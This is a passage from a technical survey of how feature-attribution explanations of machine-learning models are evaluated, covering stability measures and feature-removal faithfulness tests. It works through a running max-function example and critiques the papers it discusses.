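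Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two maps to the network rather than to the explainer. The gradient is supposed to measure the slope at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. Likewise, the gradient's ratio of 100 for the max function reflects a real corner in that function.

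## Separating an unstable explainer from an unstable model

When an explanation changes sharply between two nearby inputs, the cause may be the explainer or the model. For example, the gradient of the max function flips because the function itself has a corner. A faithful explanation has to change where the model's behaviour changes, but a stability score penalises that change.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this objection themselves in 2018, and their answer depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging the model wants to see its quirks, including the abrupt ones. Someone using the model to understand the phenomenon behind the data wants an explanation that also holds for similar cases. For example, a doctor studying what makes tissue malignant needs such an explanation because changing a few pixels in an image does not change the disease.

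The doctor's purpose is a good reason to want stable explanations, but a weaker reason to prefer whichever explainer produces them. If the model's slope changes sharply between indistinguishable images, the model is a poor guide to the tissue, and a smoother attribution would hide this. The cause of the instability therefore matters most when someone uses stability scores to choose an explainer. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* that the local Lipschitz estimate can then favour a less correct explainer, such as Fake-CAM, which gives every image the same explanation.

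### Dividing by the change in the model

One remedy is to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour instead of the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that a model can behave differently on two inputs even when it assigns them the same class. They trained a small neural network on a toy dataset of circles and perturbed test points without changing the predicted class. Some perturbed points had hidden-layer activations far from those of the original point and close to those of the other class.

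They propose three measures, all of which start from the percentage change in each score. Relative Input Stability divides this by the percentage change in the input:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}.$$

The inner divisions are feature by feature, $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a chosen measure of length (Euclidean when $p=2$), and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small floor that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability. Relative Representation Stability (RRS) replaces $x$ in the denominator with the model's internal representation, such as the activations of a hidden layer. Relative Output Stability (ROS) divides by $\max(\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p, \epsilon_{\min})$, where $h$ gives the model's logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities.

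Only neighbours with the same predicted class as $x$ count. Agarwal and colleagues also add this condition to the 2018 estimate, whose original definition lacks it. The percentages improve on the original ratio because they remove its dependence on the size of the scores.

They also create a problem when a score is zero, as in the running example. From $x = (1.01, 1.00)$ to $x' = (1.00, 1.01)$, each input changes by about 1% and each Shapley value by about 2%, so the Shapley value's RIS for this pair is about 2. The gradient's RIS is undefined because its second score at $x$ is zero and the formula divides by it. The RIS of gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion is undefined for the same reason. The floor applies only to the denominator of the main fraction, and the formula has no rule for a zero score. Zero scores are common in practice. For example, gradient times input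 gives a score of zero to every feature whose value is zero, such as each black background pixel of a handwritten digit.

ROS has a further difficulty here because the output is 1.01 at both inputs, so the formula divides by the floor. The Shapley value's attributions moved by only 2%, yet it scores 280 with a floor of 0.0001 and 28,000 with a floor of 0.000001. Dividing by the output change also does little to keep a correct gradient from being rated unstable. The attacks by Ghorbani and Dombrowski held the output almost constant while the slope, and therefore the model's local behaviour, changed. In such cases ROS divides by a number close to zero.

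RRS can reflect the switch between the two inputs. A small network can compute the larger of two positive numbers as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with hidden units for $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2$. The first unit goes from 0.01 at $x$ to −0.01 at $x'$, a change of 200%, so the Shapley value's RRS is only 0.014. But another network could copy both inputs in its first layer and subtract them in the second. Its first-layer representation changes as little as the input does, and the RRS is about 2. The second network scores 140 times worse than the first, even though both compute the same function and have the same Shapley values.

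Agarwal and colleagues give two bounds that link the measures:

$$\mathrm{RIS} < \lambda_1 L_1 \times \mathrm{RRS}, \qquad \mathrm{RRS} < \lambda_2 L_2 \times \mathrm{ROS}.$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on the sizes of the input and the hidden representation. The reasoning is that a small change in the input cannot move the representation far if the layer stretches changes only slightly. In the experiments, the measured value never exceeded the first bound, which was on average 233% above it.

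I don't think the first bound is a theorem, however.

Its derivation treats the length of a vector of percentage changes as the total change divided by the total size, but the two differ when features differ in size. The printed $\lambda_1$ is also inverted relative to the previous step. In the first of the two networks above, the bound fails with either version of $\lambda_1$: the Shapley value's RIS is 1.99, while the right-hand side is at most about 0.03.

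The experiment covered three tabular datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, with income as the target). For each dataset, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, drew 100 test points and generated 50 random perturbations of each. The seven explainers were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigns random scores. SmoothGrad, which smooths the gradient by averaging it over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on RRS and ROS, outperforming the others by 12.7% on average.

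That lead is modest for a maximum taken over only 50 random neighbours. They also found that every explainer had a lower median RIS than RRS or ROS, and they argue that RRS and ROS better capture the stability of the underlying model. The comparison cannot support that argument because the three ratios have different denominators.

### Checking whether the scores predict the output

Xu-Darme and colleagues take a different route and treat the attribution as a forecast. If the scores are slopes, they define a straight-line approximation of the model around $x$:

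$$E_x(z) = f(x) + \phi(x)\cdot(z - x).$$

A neighbour $x'$ has its own approximation $E_{x'}$. Local Surrogate Stability (LSS) compares the two forecasts at the midpoint $m$ between the inputs:

$$\mathrm{LSS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|<\epsilon} \frac{|E_x(m) - E_{x'}(m)|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

Two different attributions can agree at the midpoint if the model itself changes between the inputs. Substituting $m = (x+x')/2$ makes the numerator easier to interpret:

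$$|E_x(m) - E_{x'}(m)| = \left|\tfrac12\big(\phi(x)+\phi(x')\big)\cdot(x'-x) - \big(f(x')-f(x)\big)\right|.$$

So LSS checks whether the average of the two attributions predicts the change in the output. This is closer to a test of faithfulness than to a comparison of explanations. A change in the scores that is perpendicular to the step from $x$ to $x'$ does not affect the result for that pair.

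For the running pair, all six explainers get a perfect 0, because their average scores for the two features are equal and the features' values change by equal and opposite amounts. This includes the gradient, even though it flips across the pair. More generally, as the input approaches the corner of the max function, the gradient's Lipschitz ratio grows without limit, but its LSS stays below 0.71.

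The explainers give different results when a step changes the output. The table shows their results for a move from $(1.01, 1.00)$ to $(1.02, 1.00)$, which raises the output by 0.01.

| Explainer | Lipschitz ratio | LSS ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.015 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.015 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0.985 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.485 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.5 |

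The constant explainer no longer gets a perfect score, but the Shapley value does hardly any better, because its scores are shares of the whole output, not slopes. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do well only because the inputs happen to be close to 1, which makes contributions almost equal to slopes. LSS is therefore a reasonable test for gradients and LIME coefficients but misleading for contributions.

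Xu-Darme and colleagues tested nine explainers on 50 photographs, with 50 neighbours of each. They drew the neighbours either at random or by a search that lowered the model's score for the predicted class. Fake-CAM had the worst LSS, with 3.70 for random neighbours and 3.18 for searched ones, compared with 0.00 and 0.39 for the gradient. But a second constant map, bright only in the centre of the image, scored 0.61 and 1.42, close to the 0.59 and 1.30 of FEM, a genuine explainer that uses the network's internal features.

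A constant explainer's LSS thus depends on the size of its scores. A map of zeros predicts no change in the output, so its LSS is almost perfect wherever the output hardly changes. This may be why LSS separated explainers so poorly in *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025), which applied both measures to seven explainers of a vision transformer that classifies photographs of Mexican buildings. The Lipschitz ratio ranged from 1.8 to 13.5, but LSS only from 0.0019 to 0.005, with four explainers tied at 0.0019.

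### Why a smooth model gives stable Shapley values

For some explainers, we can derive mathematically how much instability the model can cause. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) starts from a property of the model called probabilistic Lipschitzness. A model has this property with constant $L$ if, for two random inputs within distance $r$ of each other, the outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This definition allows rare jumps in the output, so it suits neural networks better than a condition that must hold everywhere.

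They define the matching property of an explainer as its astuteness, the probability that two such inputs get explanations no more than $\lambda$ times as far apart as the inputs:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \Pr\big[\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_p \le \lambda\|x-x'\|_p \,\big|\, \|x-x'\|_p \le r\,\big].$$

Their theorem for SHAP states that the astuteness is at least $1-\beta$ when $\lambda = 2d^{1/p}L$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\beta \ge \alpha$. The proof uses the fact that a Shapley value averages differences between two model outputs. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each output by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$, because setting the same features to zero in both inputs cannot push them further apart. Each score therefore changes by at most $2L$ times that distance, and combining $d$ scores multiplies the bound by $d^{1/p}$.

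The max function has $L = 1$, so with Euclidean distance the theorem limits the ratio for its Shapley values to $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.8$. The true ratio near the running input is at most about 1.14. For a 784-pixel digit image the limit is $56L$, which is too loose to be of much use for a particular image.

Khan and colleagues prove similar results for explainers that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion, and for RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks. The gradient cannot have such a guarantee, because the max function is as smooth as the theorem requires but its gradient still jumps.

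The theorem guarantees that a smooth model has stable Shapley values, but the converse doesn't hold. If exact Shapley values change faster than the theorem allows, the model must be changing quickly somewhere, possibly at an input with some features set to zero. The model may be less smooth on such inputs than on ordinary data, which is why $\beta$ can exceed $\alpha$. The theorem applies only to exact Shapley values, not sampled estimates.

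### Choosing neighbours that the model treats alike

Another way to take the model into account is to restrict which neighbours count. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, argue that perturbed records in a table should resemble the observed data, since random changes can produce records unlike any the model has learned from. One property they require of a stability measure is that realistic neighbours give a higher score than unrealistic ones. This is plausible, but requiring it assumes a result that should be tested by experiment.

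*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counts two inputs as similar only if they are close together and their logits for the predicted class differ by at most $\delta$. The paper adds the second condition because small perturbations can change the prediction. In one of its examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel changed the predicted class of about half the resulting images, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. The paper's measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation at $x$ and the explanations at similar inputs.

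To find such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. Each original image needs its own generator, trained on about 1,500 copies of that image. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

Kiourti and colleagues then compared an accurate and an inaccurate model on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the models were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate, the max-sensitivity measure of Bhatt and colleagues ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate model and fourth for the inaccurate one. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order for both models on every dataset, which Kiourti and colleagues take as evidence that it measures the explainer and not the model.

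A simpler explanation for the constant ranking is that the definition of OSR does not rescale the scores, so an explainer that produces large scores on every model will rank badly on every model. A constant explainer would always rank first. The method for finding neighbours also fits the definition poorly. The examples shown use $\delta = 5$, a deliberately large value that readmits many of the output differences the definition was supposed to exclude. As printed, the penalty in the generator's training falls to zero once the logit has dropped by $\delta$ or more, which is the reverse of what the definition requires.

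Even with perfect neighbours, OSR would not separate the explainer's instability from the model's in the running example. The model gives the same output at both inputs, so OSR treats them as similar and counts the gradient's flip in full as instability, even though the flip is correct.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines an Explanation Reliability Index as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the explanation's average drift under some small, ordinary change. The formula does not include the model's response to that change. Versions of the index cover noise in the input, duplicated features, successive checkpoints of a model in training, shifts in the data, and consecutive steps in a time series.

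The version for duplicated features measures how much an explanation changes when a duplicate is removed, which input noise does not test. Suppose a model receives the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If each copy scores 0.25, and the remaining copy scores 0.5 once the other is removed, the explanation has drifted by 0.25. It is debatable whether this is a fault, because one of the principles behind the Shapley value is that features that play the same role should get equal credit.

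Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explainer gets the maximum reliability of 1. In one of their tests, they trained a linear model on the features that each explainer ranked highest. The model explained none of the variation in the target when trained on the constant explainer's features, but 87% when trained on those from gradient times input, whose reliability over time was only 0.21.

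Some of their other results are hard to accept. Random scores ought to differ from one step to the next, but on Norwegian electricity data they had a drift over time of 0.006, against 0.95 for Integrated Gradients, which would make the random scores almost perfectly reliable. They also drifted less than Integrated Gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT on the other two datasets in the comparison. One reported drift for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. MCIR, the method that scored best, has zero drift by construction.

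### Repeated runs, retrained models and added features

Researchers also use "stability" for quantities that do not involve neighbouring inputs at all. The table sets them beside the kind discussed so far.

| What varies | What is compared | Possible causes of a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Explanations of neighbouring inputs | The explainer, the model or both |
| The explainer's random sampling | Repeated explanations of one input | Sampling noise, or features of nearly equal importance |
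| The training data | Explanations of one input from several models | Models that rely on different features, or a noisy explainer |
| The features shown to the model | Predictions | A selection that omits something decisive, or a model that handles masked inputs badly |

Repeated runs give the cleanest separation of explainer from model. The input and the model stay fixed, so any variation must come from the explainer. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They measure how far two distributions $p$ and $q$ are apart by

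$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart, 0.9 in their experiments.

On a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for every input in the customer churn and diabetes datasets, for 96% of inputs in the phone price dataset and for 74% in the heart disease dataset. SHAP's scores for churn and diabetes were nearly identical across runs because it used enough samples to remove almost all the noise. The comparison therefore depends on the number of samples as well as the method.

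A low $k$ can also come from the model. The Shapley values in the running example are 0.51 and 0.50. If an explainer estimates both with normally distributed noise, the standard deviation must be below about 0.0037 for the two to count as separate. An accurate explainer with slightly more noise fails to separate them because the two features are almost equally important to the model. Conversely, Conti and colleagues note that a completely unfaithful explainer can reach the maximum $k$, as one that always returns the same distinct scores would.

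Retraining tests whether an explanation reflects something that similar models share. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, split the training data into five parts and train five models, each without one of the parts. For each image, they compare the explanation from the model that never saw it with those from the other four. The distance between two explanations is one minus the absolute value of the rank correlation between their scores. (The absolute value has an odd effect: two explanations with exactly opposite rankings count as identical.)

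Their first measure, mean generalizability (MeGe), is $1/(1+\bar\delta)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average distance between explanations when both models classify the image correctly. Their second, relative consistency (ReCo), also uses pairs in which only one model is correct. Explanations should differ more in these pairs, and ReCo measures how well a single cut-off distance separates them from the pairs in which both models are correct. It ranges from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. An explainer that always returns the same map gets a perfect MeGe but a ReCo of 0, since its explanations do not differ when the predictions do.

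On 50 ImageNet classes, RISE scored 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo, while SmoothGrad scored 0.36 and 0.02. Yet SmoothGrad was the most stable explainer in Agarwal and colleagues' tests with input noise. The data and models differ, but the contrast suggests that the two kinds of stability should be treated separately.

The model had a large effect on these scores. On CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks of similar accuracy, whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. With the 1-Lipschitz networks, ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.15 to 0.81 for the gradient. It fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++, which scores regions using a late layer of the network. A low score can therefore come from the model rather than the explainer. Two equally accurate models can rely on different features, and faithful explanations of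 them should differ when they do.

The last kind of stability concerns the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) turns an attribution into a selection of features, usually the highest-scoring ones, and masks the rest. The selection is hard-stable with radius $r$ if unmasking any $r$ or fewer features leaves the prediction unchanged. In one example, a vision transformer correctly classifies a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle from only the regions LIME selected, but predicts "coral reef" when three more regions are unmasked. Comparing LIME's explanations of neighbouring photographs would not reveal this weakness, because it lies in what the selection leaves out.

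Checking every possible addition is infeasible for a large input. An earlier method, multiplicative smoothing, avoids this by replacing the classifier with its average prediction over randomly masked copies of the input. This average changes slowly as features are added, which allows a proof of hard stability. But the proof applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, the guaranteed radius is often small, and heavy smoothing lowers accuracy.

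Jin and colleagues instead define soft stability as the proportion of additions of up to $r$ features that preserve the prediction, and estimate it by random sampling. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of features. For any classifier, without smoothing, 150 samples are enough to estimate the proportion to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. They also offer a sampling test for hard stability, which requires that no addition change the prediction. If 22 random additions all preserve the prediction, we can be 90% confident only that at most a tenth of all additions would change it.

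Both versions also depend on how many features the explanation selects. An explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable because there are none left to add, so a stability rate is hard to interpret without the size of the selection.

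## Measuring faithfulness by removing features

An explainer that gives the same explanation for every input gets a perfect stability score without using the model, so faithfulness needs a separate test. The most common tests assume that if a feature contributed to the output, removing it should change the output. An evaluator scores or ranks the features, replaces some of them with a baseline value, runs the model again, and compares the change in the output with what the attribution implies.

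The measures differ in which features the evaluator removes, how many at a time, and how they make the comparison. In the formulas below, $x^{\setminus S}$ is the input $x$ with the features in the set $S$ replaced by their baseline values, and $x^{S}$ is the input with only those features kept. For a classifier, $f$ is the probability of the class predicted for the original input, even if the model predicts a different class for the altered input.

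The running example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $x = (1.01, 1.00)$, illustrates the main difficulty. With a baseline of zero, removing $x_1$ alone lowers the output by 0.01 and removing $x_2$ alone does not change it, which matches occlusion's scores. But removing both lowers the output by 1.01, to zero. Each input can stand in for the other, so removing them separately makes both look unimportant.

### One feature at a time

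In their paper on self-explaining networks, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed each feature alone, recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability, and correlated the drops with the scores:

$$F(x) = \operatorname{corr}_{i}\big(\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x^{\setminus\{i\}})\big).$$

This single-feature faithfulness correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. They computed it at many points in several UCI datasets for LIME, SHAP and their own networks. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied it to small colour photographs. Removing each of the 1,024 pixels in every image would have taken too long, so they used the same 100 random pixels throughout.

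Occlusion's scores are these same drops, so with the same baseline its correlation is 1 on any model (or undefined if all the drops are equal). In effect, the measure tests how well an explainer agrees with occlusion.

That can go wrong when features are redundant. Take $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$ at $(1.01, 1.00, 1)$, where the third feature is included because a correlation over two features can only be 1, −1 or undefined. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 0.01, 0 and 0.1, so the minor third feature looks the most important by far. The Shapley values are $(0.51, 0.50, 0.10)$, which seems a fair division of the output, but their correlation with the drops is −0.99.

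### Random groups of features

Bhatt and colleagues remove several features together and compare the drop with the sum of their scores:

$$F_n(x) = \operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S})\Big).$$

The evaluator fixes the group size $n$ in advance, and a higher score is again better. Even 20 features can form 15,504 different groups of five, so the evaluator has to sample groups at random, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

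The choice of $n$ can reverse the result. For the three-feature example, there are only three groups of each size, so we can calculate the correlations exactly:

| Explainer | Scores | Groups of one | Groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0, 0.1) | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| Shapley value | (0.51, 0.50, 0.10) | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | (1, 0, 0.1) | −0.34 | 0.43 |

Groups of two include the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Removing both features lowers the model's output by 1.01, which reveals the redundancy. In a larger input, a random group rarely contains both members of a particular pair. With 784 pixels and groups of 50, the chance is about 0.4%, so a redundant pair would have almost no influence on the estimate.

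Shapley values do well because they average the effects of adding a feature to groups of every size. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed explaining credit denials by listing the factors with the largest Shapley values. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that this procedure ranks notices of a given length exactly as a subset correlation would if the evaluator drew groups of all sizes with suitable weights.

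Both correlations ignore the overall size of the scores, whereas infidelity, the subject of the next section, takes it into account.

### Removal in order of rank

Other measures use only the order of the scores. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, remove the highest-ranked part of an image first, then the next, and so on for $L$ steps. If $S_k$ holds the $k$ highest-ranked parts, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop along the way:

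$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k})\big].$$

A good ranking makes the output fall early, so higher is better. The final figure is an average over images.

Samek and colleagues divided each photograph into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the first 100 blocks, 15.7% of the image, with random colours. They repeated this ten times for each of 5,040 images from three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three. Deconvolution, which passes signals backwards through the network and discards the negative ones, came second. The gradient came last, and on one dataset, SUN397, it did worse than a random order. The classifier had learned from a different collection of photographs, and they suggest that its gradients were unreliable on images unlike its training data.

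*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two curves. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as the evaluator removes pixels, highest-ranked first, and a small area under it is good. The insertion curve plots the same probability as the evaluator restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, so a large area is good. With matching steps and baseline, the deletion area equals the original output minus the average drop, which is AOPC, so the two metrics carry much the same information.

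Feature-removal tests were designed to avoid depending on human judgement. Many earlier evaluations checked whether the highlighted pixels fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. If a network recognises a car partly from the road beneath it, a faithful attribution would highlight the road and get a lower score for pixels outside the box.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few important regions, while insertion favours maps that spread the scores more widely and so restore useful secondary detail. With finer versions of the paper's own maps, the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper prefers deletion because it starts at the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts far away.

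### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, test a rationale, which is a set of words $R$ selected as the basis for a prediction. They use two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R}).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale remains, so lower is better, despite the name. An attribution is tested by using its highest-scoring words as the rationale. Either the number of words matches the average length of the rationales people marked in the dataset, or the drop is averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

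On film reviews, LIME had an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.187 and an averaged sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Values can also be negative. LIME's sufficiency was −0.154 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, which means the model was on average more confident with only the selected words than with the full text.

A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the running example, keeping only $x_1$ preserves the whole output, so its sufficiency is a perfect 0, but deleting it lowers the output by only 0.01. The opposite happens with $\min(x_1, x_2)$. At the same input, the output is 1.00, and deleting either number reduces it to 0. This makes $x_1$ perfectly comprehensive but completely insufficient, because keeping it alone means deleting $x_2$. A text classifier might behave like the max function on a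 review that contains both "superb" and "excellent", and more like the min function on "not good".

Ranking measures hardly distinguish the two possible orders for the max function:

| Measure | $x_1$ ranked first | $x_2$ ranked first | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | 0.340 | 0.337 | higher |
| Deletion area | 0.7525 | 0.7575 | lower |
| Insertion area (from zero) | 0.7575 | 0.7525 | higher |
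| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | 0.01 | 0 | higher |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | 0 | 0.01 | lower |

Shanklin and colleagues construct a less symmetrical case with four features, in which adding a feature never lowers the output. The full output is 20, and removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Selecting the two features with the largest individual drops gives features 1 and 2, but that pair alone produces an output of only 1. Of the three pairs in the example, features 2 and 3 are the most sufficient, features 3 and 4 are the most comprehensive, and features 1 and 2 rank last on both measures.

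| Features selected | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 |

They conclude that neither measure is a faulty version of the other. A list of words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it, and the evaluator has to decide which meaning the explanation is supposed to have. The two measures also give different results on real models. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights did better than random scores on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

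### Adding noise instead of removing features

Two related measures disturb features without removing them. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of models that use tabular data, calls them the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU):

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x + \text{noise on the top } k)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x + \text{noise on the rest})\big|.$$

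Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random noise, and the reported score combines the results for different values of $k$. Higher PGI and lower PGU are better. Because the formula uses absolute changes, a rise in the output counts as much as a fall. Adding noise to a word makes little sense, so for text *In-Context Explainers* (2023) removes words instead, which makes the two scores similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

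Testing with noise favours explainers that measure slopes. In *OpenXAI*'s test of a logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of credit applicants, the gradient had a PGI of 0.076 and SHAP only 0.045, barely above the 0.039 for random scores. In a linear model like this one, noise of a given size moves the raw score in proportion to the feature's weight, and the gradient ranks features by weight. A feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so a feature with an average value scores close to zero however large its weight. SHAP's low PGI therefore doesn't show that its explanations were nearly useless.

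PGI also depends on the size of the noise. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) considers a model that returns 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, at the point $(2, 2)$. The second feature has no effect, so an attribution that ranks the first feature higher should get a better PGI. But noise on $x_1$ changes the output only if it pushes $x_1$ below zero. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, this happens about once in 30,000 draws, so a practical test would give both rankings a PGI of zero. PGI would show the difference more often with wider noise, but the paper found it unstable there as well.

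### Choosing the baseline value

Sarpong and Commey list the usual replacements: zero, the average over the data, a value from a random training example, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred image. Bhatt and colleagues mention two more, a baseline where the model's output is close to zero and one learned by a generative model.

These choices change what the explanation is about. Suppose both inputs of the max function average 1.00 in the data. Removing both lowers the output by 1.01 if the baseline is zero, but by only 0.01 if the baseline is the average. The zero baseline addresses why the output is 1.01 rather than 0, while the average baseline addresses why it is slightly above its usual value. Some baselines also make it impossible to test certain features. If zero means black, replacing a black pixel in a handwritten digit with zero leaves the image unchanged,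 so an evaluator cannot measure that pixel's effect, even where the empty space distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

The purpose of an explanation sometimes narrows the choice of baseline. US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues note that the official guidance accepts comparing an applicant with the average of applicants at or just above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure uses the profile of an approved applicant. The choice among these three baselines could change the reasons given for the same rejection.

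Researchers agree less about how to replace removed features in images. Samek and colleagues tried four replacements on SUN397 and measured the gap in the network's output between removing the least relevant blocks first and removing the most relevant first. Blurring a block barely affected the network, and filling it with the average colour lowered the output only slowly. Random colours worked much better, whether they were drawn uniformly or matched the statistics of real images. Petsiuk and colleagues also found that blurring small regions fails for deletion, since a good network can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

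They had the opposite problem with insertion. If an evaluator restores an oval patch onto a plain canvas, the network may classify the result as a balloon. They therefore used constant values for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion. The replacements that remove the most information also tend to leave the least natural images, which is a problem for every measure described so far.

### Off-distribution inputs

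A photograph with a tenth of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the model's confidence drops, the drop alone does not show whether the removed pixels held the evidence for the class or the model is reacting to an input unlike those it was trained on.

Two models that agree on every real input can even get different results. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings of the same temperature and never differ by more than 0.1. Compare the max function with

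$$g(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(|x_1 - x_2| - 0.5).$$

The second term is zero unless the readings differ by more than 0.5, so the two models are identical in practice. Yet replacing $x_1$ with zero costs 0.01 in the first model and 1.51 in the second. Any score based on this removal reflects how the model treats pairs of readings that never occur. (An engineer who expects sensors to fail might want to know this, but it says little about why the model gave its answer when both sensors worked.)

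Comparing several explainers on the same test may not cancel out the problem, because they remove different features. One explainer may blacken a compact block and another a scatter of isolated pixels, and one pattern may be much less like the network's training images than the other.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that a model's behavior on inputs with features removed is determined by its random starting weights and built-in tendencies, not by its training. The same attribution could therefore score differently on two networks that learned the same task equally well, for reasons unrelated to the task.

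A natural remedy is to replace the removed features with values that are realistic given the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this conditional replacement from the ordinary kind, which ignores the other features, and note that the two agree only when the features are independent. Conditional replacement keeps the input realistic but can hide which features the model uses. If a model uses only the first of two thermometers with identical readings, conditional replacement restores the first reading from the second, so removing the first does not change the model's output.

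### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) train a new model on altered inputs to try to make such inputs normal for it. Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a network of the same design from scratch. A larger fall in test accuracy is better because it indicates that the pixels the explainer ranked highest held useful information.

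Removing pixels can sharply lower a network's accuracy because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a network trained only on intact images fell from 76.7% to about 0.5%. A network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the change in the type of input.

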